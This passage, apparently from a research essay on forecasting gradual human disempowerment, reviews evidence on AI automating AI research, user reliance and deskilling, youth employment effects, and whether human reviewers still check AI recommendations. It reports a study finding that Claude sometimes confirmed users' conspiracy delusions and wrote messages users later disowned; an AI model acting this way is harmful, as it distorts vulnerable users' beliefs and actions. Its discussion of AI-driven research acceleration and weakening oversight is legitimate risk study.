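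Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 and took part in some way in more than 90%, according to the company's index, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Exame explains that Claude "leads" work when it can do most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters should reconsider long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figures already exceed that threshold if "automates" means taking part in the work, but are only just over halfway to it if the word means leading the work.

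These shares don't show whether research is going faster. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) makes the same point about OpenAI's rising counts of research activity. Agents might produce thousands of experiments that nobody needed. If automation does speed up research, capability should grow faster as automation increases, and METR has looked for this inside Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Zvi Mowshowitz reports these results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) and adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the process down.

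People at the laboratories still choose the direction of research. OpenAI's staff attributed most of the central ideas behind its latest models to people, although some who work on pretraining said they had developed ideas with an AI agent, and one credited the agent with important insights. For forecasting whether people will lose influence, a steady rise in the share of ideas and priorities that come from AI would be more informative than another rise in the share of tasks it completes, because it would show that people who understand AI unusually well had begun to let it choose goals.

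Outsiders may learn about such changes late. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the data include models the company has not released. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced research abilities for their own use. Every measure based on public models would then lag behind what AI can do. Laboratories could publish each internal model's index score and the date staff began using it, which would reveal the size of the lag without releasing the models.

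## Reading signs of reliance and lost skill in individual users

Tests of AI do not show how it affects the people who use it. Some of those effects could appear in individuals within weeks or months, long before a country lost anything, so they are a natural place to look for early signs. How much people use AI is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor guide to these effects. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post about tracking gradual disempowerment, gives the example of everyone using AI to write all of their code. The usage figures would be the same whether those programmers had lost control of their work or were making all the important decisions and getting far more done.

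A forecaster has to distinguish between two hypotheses. Under *harmless delegation*, people hand over tasks but can still judge the results and get what they want. Under *loss of independent judgement*, they become less able or less willing to decide for themselves whether the AI is right. Use would rise under both, so a rise barely helps to tell them apart (its likelihood ratio is near 1).

Even if heavy users are worse off, their use of AI may not be the cause (the attribution problem). Li and colleagues describe a four-week trial in which people who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the types of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned made no significant difference.

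The post suggests better evidence, including interviews, self-reports, and tests of whether people can predict what a system will do. Researchers could also plant errors that a careful person should catch, to identify users who approve whatever the AI proposes. One reply warns that this method will mostly catch the kinds of failure researchers expect. It would also miss people who notice a fault in their real work but keep quiet for fear of being held liable.

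### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of individual users, tried to measure something closer to disempowerment than to usage. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors were at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

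They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgement by pressuring them to put economic growth first when they care more about wildlife. Or it might distort their action by drafting a public comment for them that misstates their position.

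A transcript rarely shows what a user values or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that the conversation could lead to one of these distortions. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls access to medicines and knows far more than the patient. That creates the potential for disempowerment, but the patient loses nothing if the doctor acts in their interest. The researchers counted disempowerment as *actual* only when the conversation contained a sign of it, such as the user regretting a message they had sent or acting on a false belief.

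One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential.

| What is distorted | Example of severe potential | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgement to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
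| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Severe potential of each type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these conversations, Claude assured users that family members or intelligence services were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote messages to partners and relatives that users sent word for word, and some users came back to say that the message "wasn't me". Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate could therefore fall simply because more programmers had started using Claude.

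The reported rates of actual distortion are probably too low in one respect, because many people who regret following an AI's advice never return to tell it. But the classifier may also have raised false alarms. When Sharma and colleagues checked it against human ratings, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human ones, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Even a small error rate matters when the events are rare. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the classifier wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false alarms. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

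The study also counted conversations rather than people. If everyone had the same number of conversations, 0.076% could mean that one user in 1,300 has only severe ones, which would be a crisis for a small group. It could equally mean that a typical user has one severe conversation in every 1,300, which might be a slight pressure on everybody. Researchers would have to follow users across conversations to learn which is closer to the truth, and privacy rules prevented this.

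### A rise that may reflect who gives feedback

A trend would be more informative for forecasting slow harms than a single week of data. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment also increased that summer, then declined towards the end of the period.

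People who rate conversations are not a random sample of users, and their reasons for giving ratings can change. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 30 have disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about simple failures, such as code that does not run. If a better model cuts those complaints to 200 and nothing else changes, the total falls to 700. The share with disempowerment potential then rises from 3% to 4.3%, although users are no more disempowered than before.

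Sharma and colleagues found that the rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain the whole increase. But complaints about simple failures could also have fallen within each topic, and users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, which the new models alone would not explain. Anthropic could measure the trend better by rating a random sample of all conversations every month and keeping the totals after deleting the conversations.

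Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three types of distortion. Approval was also above average when there were signs that users had actually come to believe something false. It was well below average when their actions or value judgements had actually gone wrong, often because they regretted what they had done. Asking people whether AI has harmed them may therefore work for regretted actions but fail for false beliefs, since people don't realise that the false things they believe are false. The same pattern means that a company that trains its models to win approval could unintentionally make them more disempowering. When Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people prefer, it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

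### When a lost skill matters

People can also lose the ability to do a task after handing it to AI, but this is not always a harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. In their view, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them, or act accordingly. Someone can also be disempowered without losing any skill, like the person who could have written an accurate comment about the forest but sent the AI's version.

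A skill also matters if people need it to correct the AI. Suppose an AI system finds 90 of every 100 growths in patients' bowels, and a doctor finds 8 of the 10 that it misses. Together they miss 2. If the doctor comes to rely on the system and finds only 5 of those 10, together they miss 5. The same decline would hardly matter if the system missed only one growth in 1,000, unless the system broke down. But a more accurate AI would not solve the problem when the question is what a person wants, because the answer depends on that person.

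Some skills seem safe to lose even though skills worth keeping depend on them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that a calculator can add fractions, but a child who never learns to add them will struggle with algebra. How to interpret a drop in scores therefore depends partly on the age of the people in the study.

Sharma and colleagues also suggest how effects on individuals could spread to society. Before AI systems compete with people directly, people working with AI will probably outcompete people working without it. If people's work with AI reflects their values less than their work alone would, economically and culturally important work could drift away from what people want, even if a person is involved in all of it.

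### Endoscopists with and without AI

The best-known field evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. Doctors judge performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

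Other explanations are more plausible. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections, including that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent looking. Two related measures, adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

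The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting effect from using AI. It followed the same 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
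|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. Neither group's results changed significantly from before AI to after it. Individually, six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could disappear after doctors stop using the system. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

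The Norwegian result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Among the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also had no comparison group that never used AI, so learning over time could have hidden a loss of skill. But it followed the same doctors throughout and removed the AI, which makes it a better model for future studies than the Polish study.

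AI may also help doctors learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later endoscopic examinations than trainees who had not. The study used existing records from only six endoscopists, so differences between a few individuals could explain the result.

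### Learning and reasoning after AI help

Randomised experiments give stronger evidence about cause, but they cover much shorter periods. Liu and colleagues ran three, with 1,222 people recruited online. In each, one group could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems while the other worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems.

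| Problems | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, comparison group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, fairer comparison | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overstated the effect because Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, a test that weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they tested participants before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipped problems was no longer significant.

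How people used the AI seemed to make a difference. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group's 77%. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it solved 89%, which suggests that more able or more motivated people had chosen to work alone.

The session lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody tested the participants again. Payment did not depend on correct answers, so some people may have lost interest in the task without losing any skill. The experiments show that brief AI help can reduce what people do immediately afterwards, but not whether the effect lasts a day.

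Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used school records to follow 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months and compared how scores changed for those who started using AI and those who never did. Six months after students started, their homework scores were 18% higher and their scores in monthly exams without AI were 20% lower. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and university eventually fell by 24% and 18%, but the full loss took about two years to appear, so a study that lasted one term would have missed most of it.

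The losses were mostly among the 81% of AI users who finished their homework faster than even the quickest students without AI. Users who spent as long on homework as everyone else had only small losses. A teacher could therefore learn more from very fast homework with high marks than from knowing that a student uses AI. The loss after five months of use also fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, which may be a sign of adjustment.

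The main weakness is that students chose when to start using AI. A student who was losing interest in school might take up AI and also do worse in exams, and the method would wrongly attribute the worse results to AI. Students also reported their own starting dates, although teachers asked them to check when they had registered.

A smaller study shows why the timing of a test matters. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 67 people to tell real news from fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new items alone. Discussing an item with the AI raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

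Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the AI that day, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. People may have been tired after talking to the AI, or briefly dependent on it, and then recovered before the next session. The study had no comparison group without AI, so accuracy might have fallen anyway, and the results leave out 38 of the 105 people who started. The study is weak evidence of lasting harm, but it shows that people can do much better with AI for a month without learning to do better alone.

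Performance with AI can also hide differences in what people can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people scored higher with AI than they did later without it. People who had never asked for AI help did better in the last phase than in the one before. But people again chose whether to ask for help, so this comparison does not show that the AI held anyone back.

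Other studies found either no harm or a benefit. Strömberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which Harvard physics students learned more in less time from an AI tutor built on teaching principles than from an active-learning class. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes an experiment on decision-making in which AI helped people while they had it but made no detectable difference to their skill afterwards. Overall, the evidence suggests that the danger comes mainly from using AI to skip the thinking that builds or maintains a skill. The evidence is strongest for students and quite weak for experienced adults, who make most of the decisions that matter for slow-onset risk.

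### A trial that could tell the two apart

Trattner proposes a way to test people who use AI to check facts, and it would also work for other kinds of judgement. It separates two quantities that are easy to confuse. The *tool-removal cost* is how much better people currently do with the AI than without it. The *epistemic transfer effect* is the difference between people who practised with AI and people who practised another way, when both face new problems without AI, perhaps one or two weeks later. Only the second can show that using AI has changed what people can do. An accountant works more slowly without a spreadsheet, for example, but this doesn't mean that spreadsheets have damaged the accountant's judgement.

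Whether AI appears to build skill also depends on the comparison group. In Trattner's invented example, people later judge 70% of claims correctly after practising with AI, 70% after practising alone, and 60% after no practice. Those who practised with AI learned something, but no more than they would have learned alone. If they also score 20 points higher whenever they have the AI, Trattner calls that extra accuracy "verification on loan" because they lose it when they no longer have the tool.

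To study a slow harm, researchers could extend the earlier idea of a trial in benefit offices and follow the same officials for years. For example, a government could give an AI adviser to a randomly chosen half of 400 officials now and to the other half in two years. Before the trial starts, and every three months afterwards, all 400 would spend a day deciding new claims without AI. The researchers would also plant some wrong recommendations in the officials' normal work, from the AI adviser in one group and from the older software in the other, and correct them before they affect anyone. The days without AI would test whether officials can still judge a claim, and the planted errors would test whether they still do so when given a recommendation. At the end, the first group would work without AI for a month and take the tests again.

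The researchers would decide in advance which skills matter and how large a loss is serious. For example, they might decide that people can safely lose the ability to calculate payments by hand but must still be able to decide claims and catch errors, and that a loss of more than 5 percentage points is serious.

| Result for the AI group, compared with the others | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Slower at working out payments by hand, but within 5 points on deciding claims and catching errors | Harmless delegation |
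| More than 5 points worse at deciding claims and catching errors, with a gap that grows over the two years and remains after a month without AI | Loss of independent judgement |
| More than 5 points worse while using AI, but level again after the month without it | A temporary loss, which regular breaks from AI might prevent |
| Too uncertain to say whether the loss is more or less than 5 points | Neither |

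The last row matters because researchers often report a non-significant difference as if it showed no effect. Trattner recommends an equivalence test, which requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within limits set in advance. If the AI group scored 1 point lower, with an interval from 4 lower to 2 higher, the result would favour harmless delegation. If it scored 4 points lower, with an interval from 9 lower to 1 higher, the difference would be neither significant nor reassuring. The Norwegian colonoscopy result is closer to the second case.

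Such a trial could still give misleading results. Regular days without AI give officials practice, which might preserve skills that officials elsewhere are losing. The researchers could check this by testing some officials only at the start and the end. Officials who find it hardest to work without AI might be the most likely to drop out, which would make the AI look safer than it is.

The comparison group is the part of a study most likely to disappear as AI use spreads. In the Chinese county that Strömberg and colleagues studied, reported AI use among secondary-school students rose from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80% by June 2025. Once nearly everyone in a profession uses AI, researchers can still take it away for a month, but that won't show what those people could do before they had it.

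## Reading signs of lost human influence in work, the economy and government

People can lose influence without losing any skill, so a forecaster also has to watch institutions. A benefit officer who can judge every claim correctly still loses influence over claims if the office stops employing benefit officers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a chain in which employers hire fewer people, wages shrink as a share of the economy, governments rely less on taxes from work, AI systems make more of the important decisions, and eventually people can't reverse those decisions.

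*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps risks step by step and distinguishes AI's direct effects, such as mass unemployment, from indirect ones, such as political instability in response to that unemployment. The data are much better for the early steps than for the later ones, so people may mistake news about jobs for evidence about human influence.

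### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists call an occupation exposed if AI could do, or help with, many of its tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied exposed occupations using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. The study followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure.

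Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

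Readers can easily mistake this for a rise in unemployment. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, cites an earlier version of the study as evidence that unemployment in exposed early-career roles had risen by 16%. That version reported a 16% relative fall in employment, which can happen without a rise in unemployment because someone who didn't get a job as a bookkeeper may have found one as a nurse.

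The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, and this rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Young people's employment also fell mainly in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, with no such pattern where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This difference is the study's best evidence that AI is a cause, because interest rates or a slump would not obviously produce it.

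Other results weaken the case. In one version of the analysis, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations falls from 18 percentage points to 9 once the researchers account for the share of workers in each occupation with degrees. Education could be a rival explanation, since the pandemic disrupted schooling. It could also be the route by which AI affects these occupations, because formal education teaches the kind of written-down knowledge that language models reproduce well.

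The exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic. Their relative position rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The end of the boom can explain about 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17.

The national evidence is less clear than the ADP figures suggest. Between 2022 and 2024, the AI employment gap for young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary by the same team, attributes the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. Forecasters of lost human influence over government would most want reliable figures for public administration.

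### France and Canada

In October 2026 the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris published a study of hiring in more than 1,500 occupations. It combined administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs with the bank's survey of firms' AI use, according to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* describes a Statistics Canada study of hiring that used labour force surveys.

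| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Payrolls, January 2021 to June 2026 | Hiring records, January 2019 to March 2026 | Household surveys, January 2006 to August 2026 |
| What the researchers compared | Number of people employed | Number of new permanent contracts | Hiring rate |
| Age group | 22–25 | 21–29 | 15–29 |
| Change in more exposed jobs since late 2022 | Down 11% | Down 28.3% | From 3.2% to 3.0% |
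| Change in less exposed jobs | Up 10% | Down 7.5% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |
| Main rival explanations | Education, the pandemic boom, remote work, interest rates | Interest rates, a correction in the technology sector, remote work | Tariffs, immigration, after-effects of the pandemic |

The French 28% is a fall in new permanent contracts, so it isn't directly comparable with the American 19%. Suppose that young people in exposed French jobs used to start 100 permanent contracts a month and end 100. Starts have fallen by 28% and endings by 23%, so 72 people would now start each month and 77 would leave. The number employed would shrink by 5 a month, a much smaller change than the fall in hiring suggests.

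The French results resemble the American ones in two ways. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that the gap between more and less exposed jobs shrinks with age, from 20.8 points for people in their twenties to 3.8 for those over 50. Employers have also adjusted by hiring less, with no rise in departures. The two countries have very different employment laws, so their agreement makes it less likely that the American result is a quirk of ADP's customers. It does little to rule out interest rates or remote work as explanations, because both affected the two countries at about the same time.

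The French researchers also compared about 6,000 firms. Nearly 600 reported using AI intensively, and these had hired fewer young people than the others since late 2022, relative to their earlier hiring. Their total employment had not fallen significantly compared with the other firms. But the survey measured intensity of use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap opened, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). A firm that stopped recruiting because of high interest rates in 2023 and adopted AI in 2025 would look the same as one that stopped recruiting because of AI.

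In Canada, the hiring rate for young people fell by about 18% in jobs less exposed to AI, but only 6% in jobs that AI might take over. This is nearly the opposite of the French result, and it fits a general slump better than an effect of AI. Prospects also worsened for teenagers, who mostly work in places such as shops and restaurants. CSLS (2026), a Canadian research centre, puts unemployment among 15- to 19-year-olds above 20% by mid-2026.

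The hiring rate in Canadian jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, noted that the rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may simply have overhired then. An earlier paper, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic, population changes and trade tensions with the United States.

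The Canadian result is also inconclusive. Surveys contain few people of a given age in a given occupation, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried a similar US survey, they found it very noisy. The Bank of Canada also gives a different account of the job market, finding that since 2019 unemployed people have had increasing difficulty getting work in highly exposed occupations, while the rate of leaving or losing a job has stayed about the same as in other occupations. AI can explain at most part of that change, because the period begins three years before ChatGPT's release.

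Given these studies, it is fairly likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. If AI were the main cause of the US and French gaps, Canada would probably have one too, unless Canadian firms adopted AI more slowly or the survey missed the gap.

### Observations that would separate the causes

To choose between the rival explanations, a forecaster needs observations that would differ depending on which explanation is correct. More months of the same employment figures would not help much, because they could fit all of them.

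| Observation | If AI is the main cause | If interest rates are the main cause | If hiring is weak everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates fall for two years | Hiring of young people in exposed jobs stays low | It recovers | It may stay low, as in other jobs |
| Hiring recovers in less exposed jobs | Exposed jobs do not follow | Exposed jobs follow if rates have fallen | Exposed jobs follow |
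| Amount of work done in exposed jobs | Steady or growing, with fewer juniors | Falls along with hiring | Falls along with hiring |
| Firms start using AI at different times | Hiring drops after each firm's own start | Hiring drops at the same time in all of them | Hiring drops at the same time in all of them |

The US gap kept widening after interest rates peaked and began to fall. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap shrank only from 17.9 points to 17.8. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

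The amount of work done is the easiest new measure to record. Insurers already know how many claims they settle each month, and translation agencies know how many words they deliver. If an insurer settles as many claims as before but recruits half as many juniors, weak demand is unlikely to explain the drop in recruitment. The insurer might have moved the work abroad, though, so it should also record where its staff are.

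Knowing when each firm started using AI would be more informative still. A 2025 study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, summarised by AI World, covered 62 million workers at 285,000 firms and counted firms as AI adopters if they advertised for staff to integrate AI. Junior hiring at these adopters slowed sharply from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing. ChatGPT had come out only months earlier, which left firms little time to reorganise their work. Some may have cut recruitment in anticipation, or for reasons that also led them to adopt AI. A large employer could get better evidence by introducing AI in its branches in random order and counting how many juniors each branch recruits over the next two years. Interest rates and slumps would affect early and late branches alike.

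### Why lost jobs are weak evidence of lost influence

Even if AI caused the whole US gap, few jobs are involved so far. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. The shortfall there is 21% of their 2022 employment, so the total is at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 0.012

or 1.2% of jobs. These are also among the lowest-paid jobs in their occupations, so the effect on total wages would be smaller.

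Even if the effect spread to ten times as many jobs, workers would lose influence only if something else also changed, such as their income, bargaining power or political weight. A country could lose a fifth of its office jobs while former clerks found other work at similar pay, unions won a shorter working week and governments that ignored voters kept losing elections. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes even the net effect on jobs as uncertain, because productivity gains could increase demand for labour.

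Workers can also lose bargaining power even when they find new jobs. Irwin and colleagues describe Engel's Pause, a period from about 1790 to 1830 when British output per worker rose rapidly but real wages stagnated. Weavers who lost their trade to power looms eventually found factory work, but they had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Job counts would not have shown most of this. The loss of bargaining power was temporary, since many working-class men won the vote in 1867 and 1884, but employers and the army still needed them then.

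Pay is a more direct sign of bargaining power than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, for young or old workers. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed occupations, and wages often adjust slowly. Resignations are also a useful sign, because people are more willing to quit, or threaten to, when they think they could find another job. Journal du Net describes the 23% fall in France as a fall in resignations, but Alliancy describes it as a fall in all endings of permanent contracts, which would include dismissals. Only a fall in resignations would suggest that workers feel less able to leave.

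Cuts in junior hiring can also reduce human influence years later. Today's junior accountants would be checking AI-prepared accounts in fifteen years. If firms stop training them, there may be nobody left who can tell whether the accounts are right, even if every current accountant keeps their job. Forecasters could compare how many people in each profession complete their training each year with how many retire.

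### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. Most rich countries publish it, and it covers the whole economy, so it measures how much production still depends on people better than employment does. It would react late, because the US gap involves so few jobs. It also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, including trade, weaker unions and recessions, which often reduce profits before wages.

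A lasting fall in labour's share of income could be harmless if workers owned the capital that replaced them. Three households might each receive $60,000 a year. The first earns all of it from work. The second earns half and gets the rest from shares it owns. The third earns half and gets the rest from a benefit that the government could cut next year. Labour's share is half in both the second and third households, but only the third depends on the government for the rest. A forecaster should therefore record who receives the income that labour loses and whether anyone can take it away.

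Labour's share also limits what a government can raise by taxing work. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula for this limit from the economists Korinek and Lockwood:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income, 1 − α is labour's share, and ε is an elasticity, which reflects how much taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 0.5 (an invented value), a labour share of 60% allows at most 46% of GDP in taxes on work. A share of 30% allows 26%, and a share of 10% allows just under 10%.

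Governments collect much less from wages than they could, so their revenue need not fall as soon as labour's share of GDP does. Suppose a government takes a third of all wages when labour's share is 60%, which gives it 20% of GDP. If the share fell to 40%, the government could still collect 20% of GDP by taking half of all wages. Its budget would look unchanged, and it would still depend on workers, but it would be much closer to the point where it had to find the money elsewhere.

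### What oil states suggest about governments

States that live on oil revenue are the nearest existing comparison for a government that no longer needs its workers' taxes. Irwin and colleagues cite Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claim that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily from oil revenue on public jobs, subsidies and services. The Gulf states are a better warning that a government can keep its citizens comfortable while giving them little say.

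Norway is the best-known exception. It had elections, independent courts and an income tax long before it found oil, and it has kept all three. Oil money may do the most damage where citizens have not yet gained control of the state. If so, there is reason for hope about today's democracies. But Norway, like every oil state so far, still depends on human staff to run the state.

Causation could also run the other way. A government that never built a working tax system will depend on oil because it has no other revenue, and it may ignore its citizens for the same reasons it never built a way to tax them. Researchers can partly address this problem by studying swings in the world oil price, which a small producer doesn't control. If governments became more responsive to citizens each time the price collapsed, that would be evidence that the source of revenue itself affects how responsive they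 are.

Budget data could show which kind of change is under way. Revenue from wage taxes could fall in several different futures, so a forecaster also needs to know what replaces it.

| What happens to revenue | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Taxes on work keep their share | The government needs workers as much as before |
| Taxes on household spending replace taxes on work | It still needs people, as consumers |
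| A few AI companies provide most of the replacement | It is becoming more like an oil state |
| Nothing replaces the lost taxes | A fiscal crisis, which could weaken citizens and government alike |

The number of taxpayers who together provide half of all revenue would be a useful summary. In a country funded by taxes on wages, it might be several million people. If it fell to a dozen companies, they would have the leverage that workers used to have. The figure could mislead where companies record their profits abroad, as Irwin and colleagues expect multinational AI firms to do, because the government would then have less money without becoming any less dependent on its citizens.

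Standard budget statistics do not separate revenue that comes from AI. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax that could, as a side effect, provide this information. Governments would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies process and charge for, in the country where people use them. Cloud providers would check the counts and report the tax due, creating an official record of paid AI use by country. The tax would have mixed effects on how much governments depend on households. Because it would fall on final consumption, governments would still need households able to buy AI services, but they would also gain a reason to welcome more automation.

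### Do human reviewers really check?

Governments have a reason to listen to people they depend on for revenue. That dependence doesn't show whether people still decide anything, and neither do official job titles. A ministry can truthfully report that an official approves every decision even if its officials approve whatever the AI recommends.

Planting errors, as in the trial of benefit offices, can expose this. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners react. Testers also need to know how often officials reject sound recommendations, because someone who rejects recommendations at random will catch some errors by luck.

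The three offices below are invented. In each, the AI system's real recommendations are wrong 1% of the time.

| Office | Planted errors rejected | Sound recommendations rejected | Overall overruling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials check carefully | 80% | 3% | 3.8% |
| Officials approve almost everything | 4% | 3% | 3.0% |
| Officials reject one case in ten to meet a target | 10% | 10% | 10.0% |

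On the overruling rate alone, the third office looks the most independent and the other two look almost the same. The planted errors show that only the first office is really checking. The test doesn't have to be large to show a difference this big. The margin of error on the 80% would be about 11 points with 50 planted errors and about 6 with 200.

The errors should vary in difficulty. An official can catch a wrong claimant's name just by paying attention, but needs judgement to notice that a recommendation applies the formally correct rule to a family it was never meant for. The harder errors matter because the official's influence comes from that judgement.

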